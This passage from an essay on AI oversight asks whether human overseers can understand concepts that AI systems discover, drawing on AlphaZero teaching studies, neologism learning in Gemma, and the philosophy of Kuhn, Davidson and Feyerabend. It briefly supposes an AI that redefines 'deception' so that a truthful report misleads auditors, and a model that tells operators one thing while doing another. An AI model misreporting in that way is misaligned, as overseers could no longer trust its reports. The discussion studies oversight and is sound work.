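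This conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the global trend, which leaves global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and counts the human brain among the systems that converge, but finds no consensus about what they are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality that they all depict.

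Even the strongest version of this evidence would have little bearing on new ideas, because captioned pictures show things people can already describe. Two models may both place beagles near spaniels and still use concepts no human has when they work on a problem no human has solved. Models trained on human photographs and text may also share human concepts only because they learned them from that data.

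Chess avoids that last difficulty. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be detected in its network's activity. This is good evidence that some concepts come from the game rather than from the people who play it.

A later study of a different chess network points the other way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts such as control of the center in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that humans lack, but the fall in accuracy is only suggestive,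 because those layers also produce the move and might discard information that is no longer needed.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and AI concepts to widen as AI improves. They argue that the two could seem to be merging while models were catching up with people, but that a system that outperforms every human must be doing something humans don't yet know how to do. This conclusion is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a system can also win by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently. Deep Blue won largely by examining far more positions than a person could. Finding out whether a superhuman system has new concepts requires looking inside it, and then trying to teach them to someone.

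### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas missing from human play and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, all of whom had held world championship titles.

They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search through possible continuations produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones.

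At each move along a line, the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of the same length, v, which they call a concept vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a single number, v · z, that measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for a v that makes this number higher throughout the preferred line than throughout the inferior ones, or lower if the plan is to avoid something. They favored vectors with few non-zero entries, to exclude anything irrelevant to the concept.

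This produced many candidates, some of which applied to only one position or matched ideas that players already had. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters:

- *Teachability.* For each concept they collected other positions in which it explained AlphaZero's plan. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the stronger version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help this student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
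- *Novelty.* They fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted from each set the basic patterns that make up its lists of numbers. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it better than the same number of human ones, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidate concepts passed both filters. The novelty filter compares a concept with AlphaZero's representations of games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

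In the human test, each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
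|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The journal article lists the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%. The six-point gain it reports fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).)

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to almost half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. A net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears.

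One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened the defenses around Black's king. Three moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

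Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas to any strong player. The grandmaster was surprised by the combination, and by the willingness to give up so much for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They could describe this concept only roughly. But if its ingredients are all familiar, it may be more like *gezelligheid* than *mass*, in that players could explain it in their existing vocabulary, though not briefly. The study is weaker evidence about concepts that would need the kind of change Carey describes.

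The preprint also examines one concept that the player did not learn. The concept may have been out of reach, four examples without any explanation may have been too few, or the later puzzles may have been harder. The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. The preprint reports that players also sometimes named AlphaZero's move when describing their thoughts but chose another. The scoring counts these cases as failures, so it may understate how much the players saw. But these cases also show that someone can think of the right idea and still not judge it to be right, and an overseer needs to be able to make that judgment.

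Four players are a small sample, and the study describes no comparison group that practiced on other material. The players may have improved partly because they realized that the answers would be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time. AlphaZero's choice is also a good guide to the best move in chess, so the players didn't need to decide whether to trust their teacher, as the overseer of a safety argument would.

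The teachability filter matters most for the question of whether people can learn every concept an AI might have. Before showing anyone a puzzle, Schut and colleagues discarded almost all the candidate concepts, including those that another AI could not learn from examples. The study shows that people can probably learn some machine concepts absent from human games, and learn them quickly, but it cannot show that they could learn all of them.

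### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will also need names for machine concepts, and propose coining *neologisms*, new words that humans and AI systems share. They accept that a long description can stand in for a missing word, but point out that words are easier to combine than descriptions, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word can also prevent a misunderstanding. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron, which makes it easy to assume that the network's version of sentiment matches the human one.

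A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Their method adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and puts it in prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. It then adjusts only the new word's embedding until the word makes the better answers more likely. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones.

Two of the three experiments each taught a human concept to Gemma, a small language model from Google. When asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, Gemma never met the requested length, but it often did once a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. A second new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The second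 word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

The third experiment went in the direction that matters to an overseer, from the model's concepts to people. Gemma wrote and graded several answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on its highest- and lowest-graded answers, so the word stood for Gemma's own idea of "good". A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense produced an effusive one, while "extremely not good" produced a refusal to give any recipe. Gemma's average grades for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured the difference only weakly. It did help people discover that Gemma gives higher grades to rich language and lower grades to refusals, but they already had the concepts to describe that preference in ordinary English.

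In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma on new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers, and then asked it what the words meant. To check the replies, they replaced the word in the prompt with a description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the target behavior. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies, closed 83%. The single-word synonyms Gemma offered most often closed only 25%.

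Some of those synonyms make no sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. An overseer who read that an answer would be "lack" would not know that this meant short.

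A definition can therefore pass this test without informing anyone. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and perhaps to reply with random characters. It produced even more wrong answers than the training examples contained, although it contained no instruction to give wrong answers. The test measures whether a description works on a model. To test whether it works on people, one would have to give it to them and see whether they can recognize new cases, as Schut and colleagues did with their puzzles.

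The method also leaves every existing word unchanged. That suits a concept like brevity, which people can add to their vocabulary without changing anything else. It suits *force* and *mass* less well, because people have to learn them together, and Thomas Kuhn argued that learning a new theory can also mean giving up the old meanings of familiar words.

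## Incommensurability: when the new terms do not fit the old ones

For Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer of the second century, planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars. There were seven of them (the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn), and they all circled the earth. For Copernicus, in the sixteenth century, planets were bodies that circle the sun. This added the earth to the list and removed the sun and the moon, leaving six.

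Suppose a Copernican tells a follower of Ptolemy that planets orbit the sun. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet, so if the listener takes the word in that sense, the claim implies that the sun orbits itself. He will probably decide that the speaker is confused. Thinking harder about the sentence won't help him, because his word "planet" refers to a different set of bodies than the speaker's does.

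Thomas Kuhn called theories related in this way *incommensurable*, a word he borrowed from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times.

### From different worlds to a few words

Kuhn's idea of incommensurability began when he was a graduate student in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. He came across passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense because he was reading modern meanings into them. They made sense once he realized that Aristotle's word for motion covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place.

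In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn turned this experience into a general claim. He argued that when one scientific framework replaces another, supporters of the two always talk at least slightly past each other. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, use the same words with different meanings, and see different things when they look in the same direction. He wrote that they work "in different worlds", in a sense he admitted he could not explain.

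Many readers concluded that Kuhn thought scientists had no rational way to choose between theories. He denied this, and spent much of the next three decades narrowing his claim of incommensurability. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) divides this change into three stages. Kuhn first included differences in standards, observation and meaning, then concentrated on translation, and finally held that translation fails only for small groups of terms defined through one another. The rest of the vocabulary means the same in both theories.

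One of Kuhn's examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. A modern chemist can often work out what they were referring to on a particular occasion. But the meaning of "phlogiston" depended on what they meant by "element" and "principle", and modern chemistry has no equivalents for the whole group. Kuhn (1983) argues in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

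Sankey points out that a change of meaning is not enough to make translation fail. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" tomorrow, translating today's books would be easy. A phrase can also stand in for a missing word, as with the Dutch *gezelligheid*. Term-by-term translation fails when two theories sort the same things into kinds that cannot be combined. Philosophers now call this later idea of Kuhn's *taxonomic incommensurability*.

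### Why adding the new word fails

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, argued that a follower of Ptolemy cannot keep his word "planet" and add a new one, "c-planet", for the bodies that Copernicus means. His reason was what he called the *no-overlap principle*, under which two words for kinds of thing may not apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. "Dog" and "mammal" can apply to the same animal because every dog is a mammal, but nothing is both a dog and a cat.

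"Planet" and "c-planet" break this rule. Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would belong to both kinds, the sun and the moon only to the old one, and the earth only to the new one. Someone who calls Mars a planet in Ptolemy's sense expects it to circle the earth, while someone who calls it a c-planet expects it to circle the sun. A person who used both words in earnest would have conflicting expectations about the same body. Kuhn compares this to the discovery of the duck-billed platypus, which did not fit the existing categories of animals. Zoologists in that position have to redraw part of the classification rather than just add a category.

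The principle is false for nouns in general. "Pet" and "cat" overlap without confusing anyone, since some cats have no owner and some pets are dogs. The principle is more plausible for kinds that belong to a single classification and appear in scientific laws, which are the cases Kuhn cared about most. So if an AI's categories cut across an overseer's, that alone is no sign of incommensurability. Problems arise when the two sets of categories support conflicting expectations about the same things.

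The Copernican could also avoid the word "planet" by saying that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn orbit the sun. A follower of Ptolemy would understand this and could argue about it. Kuhn allows for such substitutes in particular cases. He borrows the example "the cat sat on the mat" from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. For any actual mat, one of these words will fit, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one.

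The list of six bodies similarly gives no guidance about a seventh. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, someone who had learned the Copernican concept could classify it by asking whether it circled the sun as the earth does, but someone who had only memorized the list could not. An overseer who deals with a fixed set of cases might manage with a list, but one who has to judge new cases needs the concept.

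### From untranslatable to illegible

Incommensurability seems to support a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. An AI's conceptual advance may sort things into kinds that clash with the overseer's own.
2. If it does, nobody can fully state the advance in the overseer's present terms.
3. People cannot understand what nobody can state in terms they already have.
4. Overseers cannot judge on the merits what they do not understand.
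5. Therefore, some advances by AI cannot be made legible to their overseers.

An AI could produce a classification that clashes with existing ones, though philosophers dispute how often this has happened even in human science. Prelević argues in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that Kuhn's examples do not adequately support his thesis, and that a local failure of translation does not make two whole frameworks incommensurable.

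Nobody could state such an advance fully in the old terms, but Kuhn insisted that incommensurable theories can still be compared, just as people can compare the side and the diagonal of a square as precisely as they like without a common unit. Sankey explains that this is possible because two theories can refer to the same thing even when they describe it in different words, or in the same words with different meanings. For example, a follower of Ptolemy and a Copernican can point to the same reddish light in the sky, and each can predict where it will be next month.

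Some of Kuhn's critics think that this shared reference rules out incommensurability. On the causal theory of reference, part of a word's meaning is the thing it refers to, which stays the same when theories change. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, notes that Kuhn, surprisingly, endorsed parts of this theory. The theory fits "Mars" well but fits "planet" badly, because "planet" used to refer to the sun as well.

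The argument fails because people can come to understand ideas that nobody can state in terms they already have. Physics pupils do this when they learn what force and mass are. Kuhn came to understand Aristotle by learning what Aristotle's words meant, and he said that this process produces "bilinguals, not translators". Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, shows that in 1970 Kuhn still recommended translation to scientists who could not understand each other. He later decided that they needed to learn each other's language, and that anything that could be said in one language could, "with imagination and effort, be understood by a speaker of another".

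Kindi also describes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's similar idea of acquiring "a second first language". The learner joins in with its speakers, as an anthropologist would, until she can use its words in situations that nobody has shown her. No phrase book, however sophisticated, can teach this. Someone who has learned both languages this way can also tell which parts of one have no translation into the other, and can then try to extend the poorer language, as Cicero did when he invented Latin words for Greek ideas.

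Without that premise, the argument shows only that taxonomic incommensurability can prevent an explanation in the overseer's present terms, but the overseer could still learn new ones.

### What bilingual overseers have to watch for

Kuhn thought a drawback of being bilingual was having to remember always which language a conversation is in. The same sentence can make a different statement in each language, and strong evidence for one statement may not be evidence for the other. For example, "There are seven planets" was true in Ptolemy's terms but false in Copernicus's.

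This could cause serious mistakes in a safety review. Suppose an AI develops a better classification of the ways language models mislead people and keeps the word "deception" for one category, but that category leaves out some behavior that auditors now call deception. A report using the new definition could then truthfully state that a model shows no deception, and an auditor who assumed the old definition would be badly misled. The auditor would have no warning that the meaning had changed, whereas an unfamiliar word would at least make it clear that there was something to learn.

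Kuhn held that any two human communities classify most things in the same way, and that without this overlap, a member of one would have no "bridgeheads" from which to learn the other's language. Whether AI systems will share enough concepts with people to provide bridgeheads is an empirical question, and the evidence from comparing neural networks does not settle it.

In his later work, Kuhn extended the idea to present-day specialties. He thought that each scientific field classifies some things in its own way, that no common language can express the whole content of any two fields, and that science cannot develop "increasingly powerful cognitive tools" without this separation. If he was right, many human overseers already depend on colleagues whose languages they do not speak. AI systems that create specialties quickly would add more languages, and too few people would have time to learn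 them.

### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubted that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes sense. Anyone who believes in one must think that some speakers have a language that is "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson asked how anyone could tell that they had such a language.

His argument starts from ordinary conversation. Two friends watch a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The speaker may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, which has its smaller mast further back. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" in an unusual way. The listener has to work out what the speaker believes and what he means at the same time, and does so by looking for an interpretation that makes most of the speaker's beliefs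 sensible.

Davidson argued that interpreters must assume a speaker is right about most things, an assumption he called *charity*, because otherwise they cannot begin to find out what the speaker's words mean. Interpreters who succeed will therefore find that they agree with the speaker about a great deal. If interpretation fails completely, they have no grounds for thinking that the speaker has different concepts, or even a language.

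Davidson considered the reply that a chain of translations could lead to a language that cannot be translated into English. Perhaps people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He answered that people would need some way to recognize that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian said he was, they would have reason to wonder whether they had understood him correctly.

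The same doubt applies to having one AI explain another's ideas to people. If people can't understand the explanation, the explaining AI's assurance that it is accurate gives them little reason to trust it.

Davidson also thought that Kuhn's practice undermined his theory. He remarked that Kuhn is brilliant at describing how things were before a scientific revolution in "our post-revolutionary idiom". The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly called it totally incoherent to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

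Kuhn answered that describing an old theory is different from translating it. A historian who spends several pages explaining Aristotle's word for motion is teaching readers a little of Aristotle's language, because no English word or phrase can replace that word. Kuhn held that such interpretation is both possible and essential, while translation is neither. This answer seems right, but it narrows the disagreement. Kuhn's examples are translatable if "translatable" means "learnable with enough explanation", and Davidson did not dispute that words sometimes fail to match.

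Davidson's argument is less successful against the possibility of wholly alien concepts. He concluded that people "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts, but it does not follow that nobody has them. An AI could also provide evidence he did not discuss. If its designs kept working while its explanations of them baffled everyone, people would have some reason to suspect that the explanations contained real ideas. They could not be sure, because the AI might produce its designs by one process and its explanations by another.

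Charity creates a difficulty for overseers too, since their job includes finding out where the AI is wrong. Charity allows that a speaker may be mistaken, but when an otherwise sensible speaker makes an odd claim, the listener can attribute it to a false belief or to an unfamiliar concept. Davidson held that "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" between them. In practice, asking about cases often helps. A follower of Ptolemy who asked the Copernican to name the planets would quickly discover that they used the word "planet" differently.

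### When both sides understand each other

Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of gravity. He gave a law for how strongly bodies attract each other but did not explain how one body could pull on another across empty space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of Aristotle and of Descartes required any theory of mechanics to explain such forces.

Someone could follow all of Newton's calculations, agree that the planets move as his theory predicts, and still object that a theory without a mechanism had left out the main thing. After Newton's theory won acceptance, physicists came to regard the demand for a mechanism as illegitimate. Kuhn observed that general relativity later answered the question they had dismissed. The critics had therefore asked a good question, but they were wrong to reject the theory for not answering it.

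Philosophers use the term *methodological incommensurability* for cases where two sides share no fixed standard for judging which theory is better. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness among the qualities scientists want in a theory. But he thought these guide a choice without determining it, and that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice".

Two overseers can score a pair of theories identically and still disagree about which is better, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose both give one theory 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and give its rival 6 and 8. If the first overseer gives accuracy 70% of the weight, the first theory wins by 7.5 to 6.6. If the second gives simplicity 70%, the rival wins by 7.4 to 5.5. Real disagreements are messier, because scientists also dispute what counts as simple and nobody assigns such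 numbers. Einstein described judging the basic assumptions of a theory as a "reciprocal weighing of incommensurable qualities".

This is a harder problem for overseers than taxonomic incommensurability. Legibility requires overseers to judge an advance on its merits, so they need some view of what counts as a merit. An overseer can learn from a good explanation exactly what a theory claims and which questions it leaves open, but not how much those questions should count against it. Two overseers could learn the new language equally well, have unlimited time, and still reasonably reach opposite verdicts.

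Incommensurability does not rule out all comparison between theories. Kuhn later maintained that scientists in different traditions share many values, though they weigh them differently, and a theory that fails on all of them has no defenders. Astronomers who disagreed about gravity could still compare Newton's predictions with their observations.

### Feyerabend on tests between rival theories

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Paul Feyerabend attacked a rule he found in the philosophy of his day, under which a new theory is admissible only if it contains the theories already in use in its area or is at least consistent with them. An overseer might hope to avoid these disputes by adopting a rule like this.

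His first argument was that some of the best theories in physics break the rule. In Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the center of the earth, so a stone's acceleration increases very slightly as it falls. Over a fall of 100 meters, the difference is about three parts in 100,000. Galileo could not have measured it, but it makes the two theories contradict each other. Physicists who insisted on deriving Galileo's exact law from any new theory would have had to reject Newton's.

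Newton's theory gives nearly the same numbers, and Feyerabend agreed that a new theory must match the old one wherever people have tested it, to within the accuracy of the tests. But this requirement is much weaker than the rule that a new theory must not contradict the old one. Experiments cover only part of what a general theory implies, and always with some margin of error, so several conflicting theories can fit all of them. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and the rule excludes one for contradicting the other, the remaining theory's only advantage is that it "was there first".

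Feyerabend's most original argument was that the rule also protects old theories from evidence against them. His example was *Brownian motion*, the constant jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. In its strict nineteenth-century form, the second law of thermodynamics rules out any device that keeps turning heat from its surroundings into motion, which is what a jittering grain does. Scientists had known about the jittering for decades, but showing directly that it broke the law would have required tracking a grain's exact movements and detecting the tiny amounts of heat it took from the liquid. Feyerabend held that no experiment could make these measurements.

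The refutation came from a rival, the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules and the second law holds only on average. Einstein used this theory to calculate the statistical pattern that the grains' movements should follow, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his prediction. The jittering became evidence against the strict law only once physicists had a theory that contradicted the law and explained the jittering. A rule against contradicting established theories would therefore have excluded both the kinetic theory and this evidence.

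Feyerabend thought that even the words for observations change their meaning with the theory, so incommensurable theories might have no comparable consequences at all. He therefore needed another account of how an experiment could decide between them. He imagined a robot with no senses that has only the theory and a description of the starting conditions. If the theory is good, the robot will react to its surroundings just as people do who have learned to find their way around by observation. Judging its success requires comparing behavior, without translating one theory's terms into the other's. For Brownian motion, Kuhn's later view offers a simpler account, since both sides already shared the words they needed for distances and times.

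An AI's framework could pass the robot test, and so be checkable, but still fail a legibility requirement. An overseer can ask for an explanation of a new framework without imposing the rule that Feyerabend attacked, which is that the new framework must follow from the old one. But the two demands are easy to confuse, especially if the overseer expects the explanation to use only familiar terms. Feyerabend's argument is about which theories scientists should develop and test, so it is a good reason to keep studying an AI's strange framework but a much weaker reason to act on it before anyone has devised the equivalent of Perrin's experiments.

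### Where no experiment decides

In philosophy there is often no such experiment. Feyerabend thought people had made the mind-body problem insoluble by requiring words such as "pain" and "thought" to keep their ordinary meanings in any solution. He hoped thoughts would turn out to be complex states of the brain or nervous system. A common objection was that what people mean by a thought is not the sort of thing that could have a location. He considered this irrelevant, because a better theory might give people reason to change what they mean.

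Feyerabend allowed two kinds of objection to such a theory: that it conflicts with experiments, or that it has undesirable formal features, such as being *ad hoc* (tailored to get around a particular difficulty). But if rival theories of the mind agree about every experiment, only the formal features are left, and people weigh those differently. So Feyerabend ruled out one bad reason for rejecting a new idea, but did not provide enough grounds for accepting one.

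His approach also makes it easy to get rid of a problem by changing the subject. Davidson imagined a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to stop talking about feelings and thoughts and to talk about physiological states instead. The minister could not tell whether anyone had obeyed, because the new phrases might express the same concepts as the old ones. An overseer presented with a new framework likewise cannot be sure whether its new terms express old concepts, or whether its familiar words still refer to what the overseer was worried about.

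Much conceptual work on AI safety is in a similar position. Suppose several overseers have mastered the AI's new classification of misleading behavior and agree on how to sort every recorded case with it. One wants to adopt it because it covers many kinds of failure with a few principles. Another objects that it does not explain why models behave in these ways, much as Newton's critics objected that he had not explained what causes gravity. Experiments on existing models might favor one side, and if Feyerabend is right, developing a rival classification would help people find such experiments. But nobody can safely run the most important test, giving a more capable system a real chance to cause harm.

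The overseers can still ask what the framework implies about the specific cases that worried them, such as a model that tells its operators one thing and does another. This helps them check that the framework still addresses their original concerns, but it doesn't settle how much a missing explanation should count. Kuhn wrote that in a choice between paradigms there is no standard higher than "the assent of the relevant community". Overseers may have to decide before a planned release, without the decades physicists had to reach agreement about gravity.

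## Whether some truths are beyond any human's understanding

Physicists took decades to agree about Newton's gravity, but they could understand his theory while they argued. A harder case for an overseer would be an advance that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time and a perfect teacher. Long explanations, missing concepts and clashing classifications don't show that such advances exist, because people can overcome all of these by learning. To show that they exist, one would need a reason to think that human learning has a limit.

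### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thought that human understanding has limits and that the solution to the mind–body problem lies beyond them. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

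A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that there is something to explain. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the many things we explain with atoms. The physical world would always puzzle it, although nothing about that world is inherently mysterious.

McGinn argues that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and that people have two ways of looking for this property:

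- Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
- Perception reveals the brain as an object in space, and consciousness does not seem to consist of smaller things in space. Scientists can also infer things they cannot perceive, but McGinn holds that they introduce only the concepts they need to explain their data. Physical data about the brain never require a concept that would explain consciousness.

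A bigger brain would not help, in his view, if it still formed its concepts in these two ways.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses being unable to make intuitive sense of a theory with being unable to find it. Quantum mechanics baffles physicists, but they found it and use it to make accurate predictions. This is a good answer to McGinn's remarks about how bewildering consciousness is, but it is less effective against his argument about where concepts come from, which tries to show that nobody could find a theory of consciousness. That argument is weak for a different reason: it treats introspection and perception separately. Neuroscientists can compare recordings of a person's brain with the person's reports of what they experience, and a theory that explains both together might need concepts that neither would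 require alone.

McGinn also distinguishes problems closed to some minds from problems closed to every possible mind. Only the first kind could leave people unable to follow an AI's solution, because an AI couldn't solve the second kind either.

### Why biology suggests a limit

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky gives a more general reason to expect limits. He divides open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. He calls the existence of mysteries a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit mental abilities in the same way. For example, no amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers.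 What counts as a mystery also varies by species, since ants and bees navigate in ways that people cannot match without instruments.

It would be surprising if humans were the one species without such limits. But Chomsky's argument doesn't show where the limits are, and they could lie well beyond anything an AI will discover. According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), he suggests that when people converge on the same answers, it is a sign of the mental faculty they use for science. Philosophy has a weak record of agreement, which makes Carlsmith worry about conceptual work on AI safety. If Chomsky is right, that record might mean that philosophical questions are near the edge of what people can understand. It could equally mean that philosophers lack experiments to settle their disputes.

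Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, adds an argument from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given people only the intelligence they needed to live as omnivores in the forests and savannas of Africa. If understanding all of physical reality takes abilities that didn't help them live there, people probably lack those abilities.

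The physicist David Wolpert also offers a statistical argument based on Laplace's rule of succession. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next case has it too. No other species can understand the whole of reality. With a billion species, the rule gives humans about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the exception.

But no other species can do algebra either, so the same calculation would give humans a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to do it. The evolutionary argument has a similar problem, because people can understand general relativity even though it didn't help their ancestors survive on the savanna. Wolpert recognizes this problem and suggests that tools and culture may have widened people's original abilities, but he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability.

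Wolpert's other arguments come from mathematics. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Adding one of these as an axiom produces a stronger system with gaps of its own, and this can be repeated forever. Wolpert infers that however people augment their brains, minds using stronger systems could prove things that people cannot. He also observes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, and suspects that some of reality may not be expressible that way.

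Both points also apply to AI. A computer program works with finite strings, and Gödel's theorem limits what it can prove from any fixed set of axioms. If it adopts a new axiom, people can adopt the same one, although they may want a reason to believe it. So these arguments might point to truths that neither people nor computers could grasp, but they give no reason to expect an AI to have ideas that people could not grasp.

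### The chimpanzee and the air conditioner

The most common argument that human understanding has limits is an analogy with other animals. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite* quotes the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thinks there may be crucial concepts that people are not aware of, "any more than a monkey comprehends Darwinism or meteorology". Another version uses the example of a chimpanzee, which could never learn why an air conditioner works.

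The tenth-century householder would not recognize the design either, so the chimpanzee must lack more than knowledge of physics. The householder can ask what the compressor is for, follow a written instruction, and use one definition to learn the next, while the chimpanzee can't take the course. People would be in the chimpanzee's position only if they lacked some further ability that matters as much for learning as language does.

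Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that there may be no such ability. They compare other animals to an adding machine, which can only add, and humans to a general-purpose computer, which can run any program if it has enough memory and time. A newer computer may be a million times faster than an old one, but the old one could eventually calculate anything the newer one can. If human thought is like this, an AI cannot surpass human understanding in the way that humans surpassed chimpanzees.

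They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and might have concluded that people would never understand curved space, because nothing in human surroundings had prepared them for it. The aliens would have been wrong, since people with much the same biology now understand it. This is a useful warning against declaring ideas out of reach. But the history of science records only the ideas that people managed to have, so we can't tell from it how many they missed.

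The analogy with chimpanzees therefore shows what a permanent limit on understanding would be like, but it gives little evidence that people have one. It can't be dismissed entirely, because a chimpanzee doesn't know what it is missing, and people might not either.

### Universal explainers

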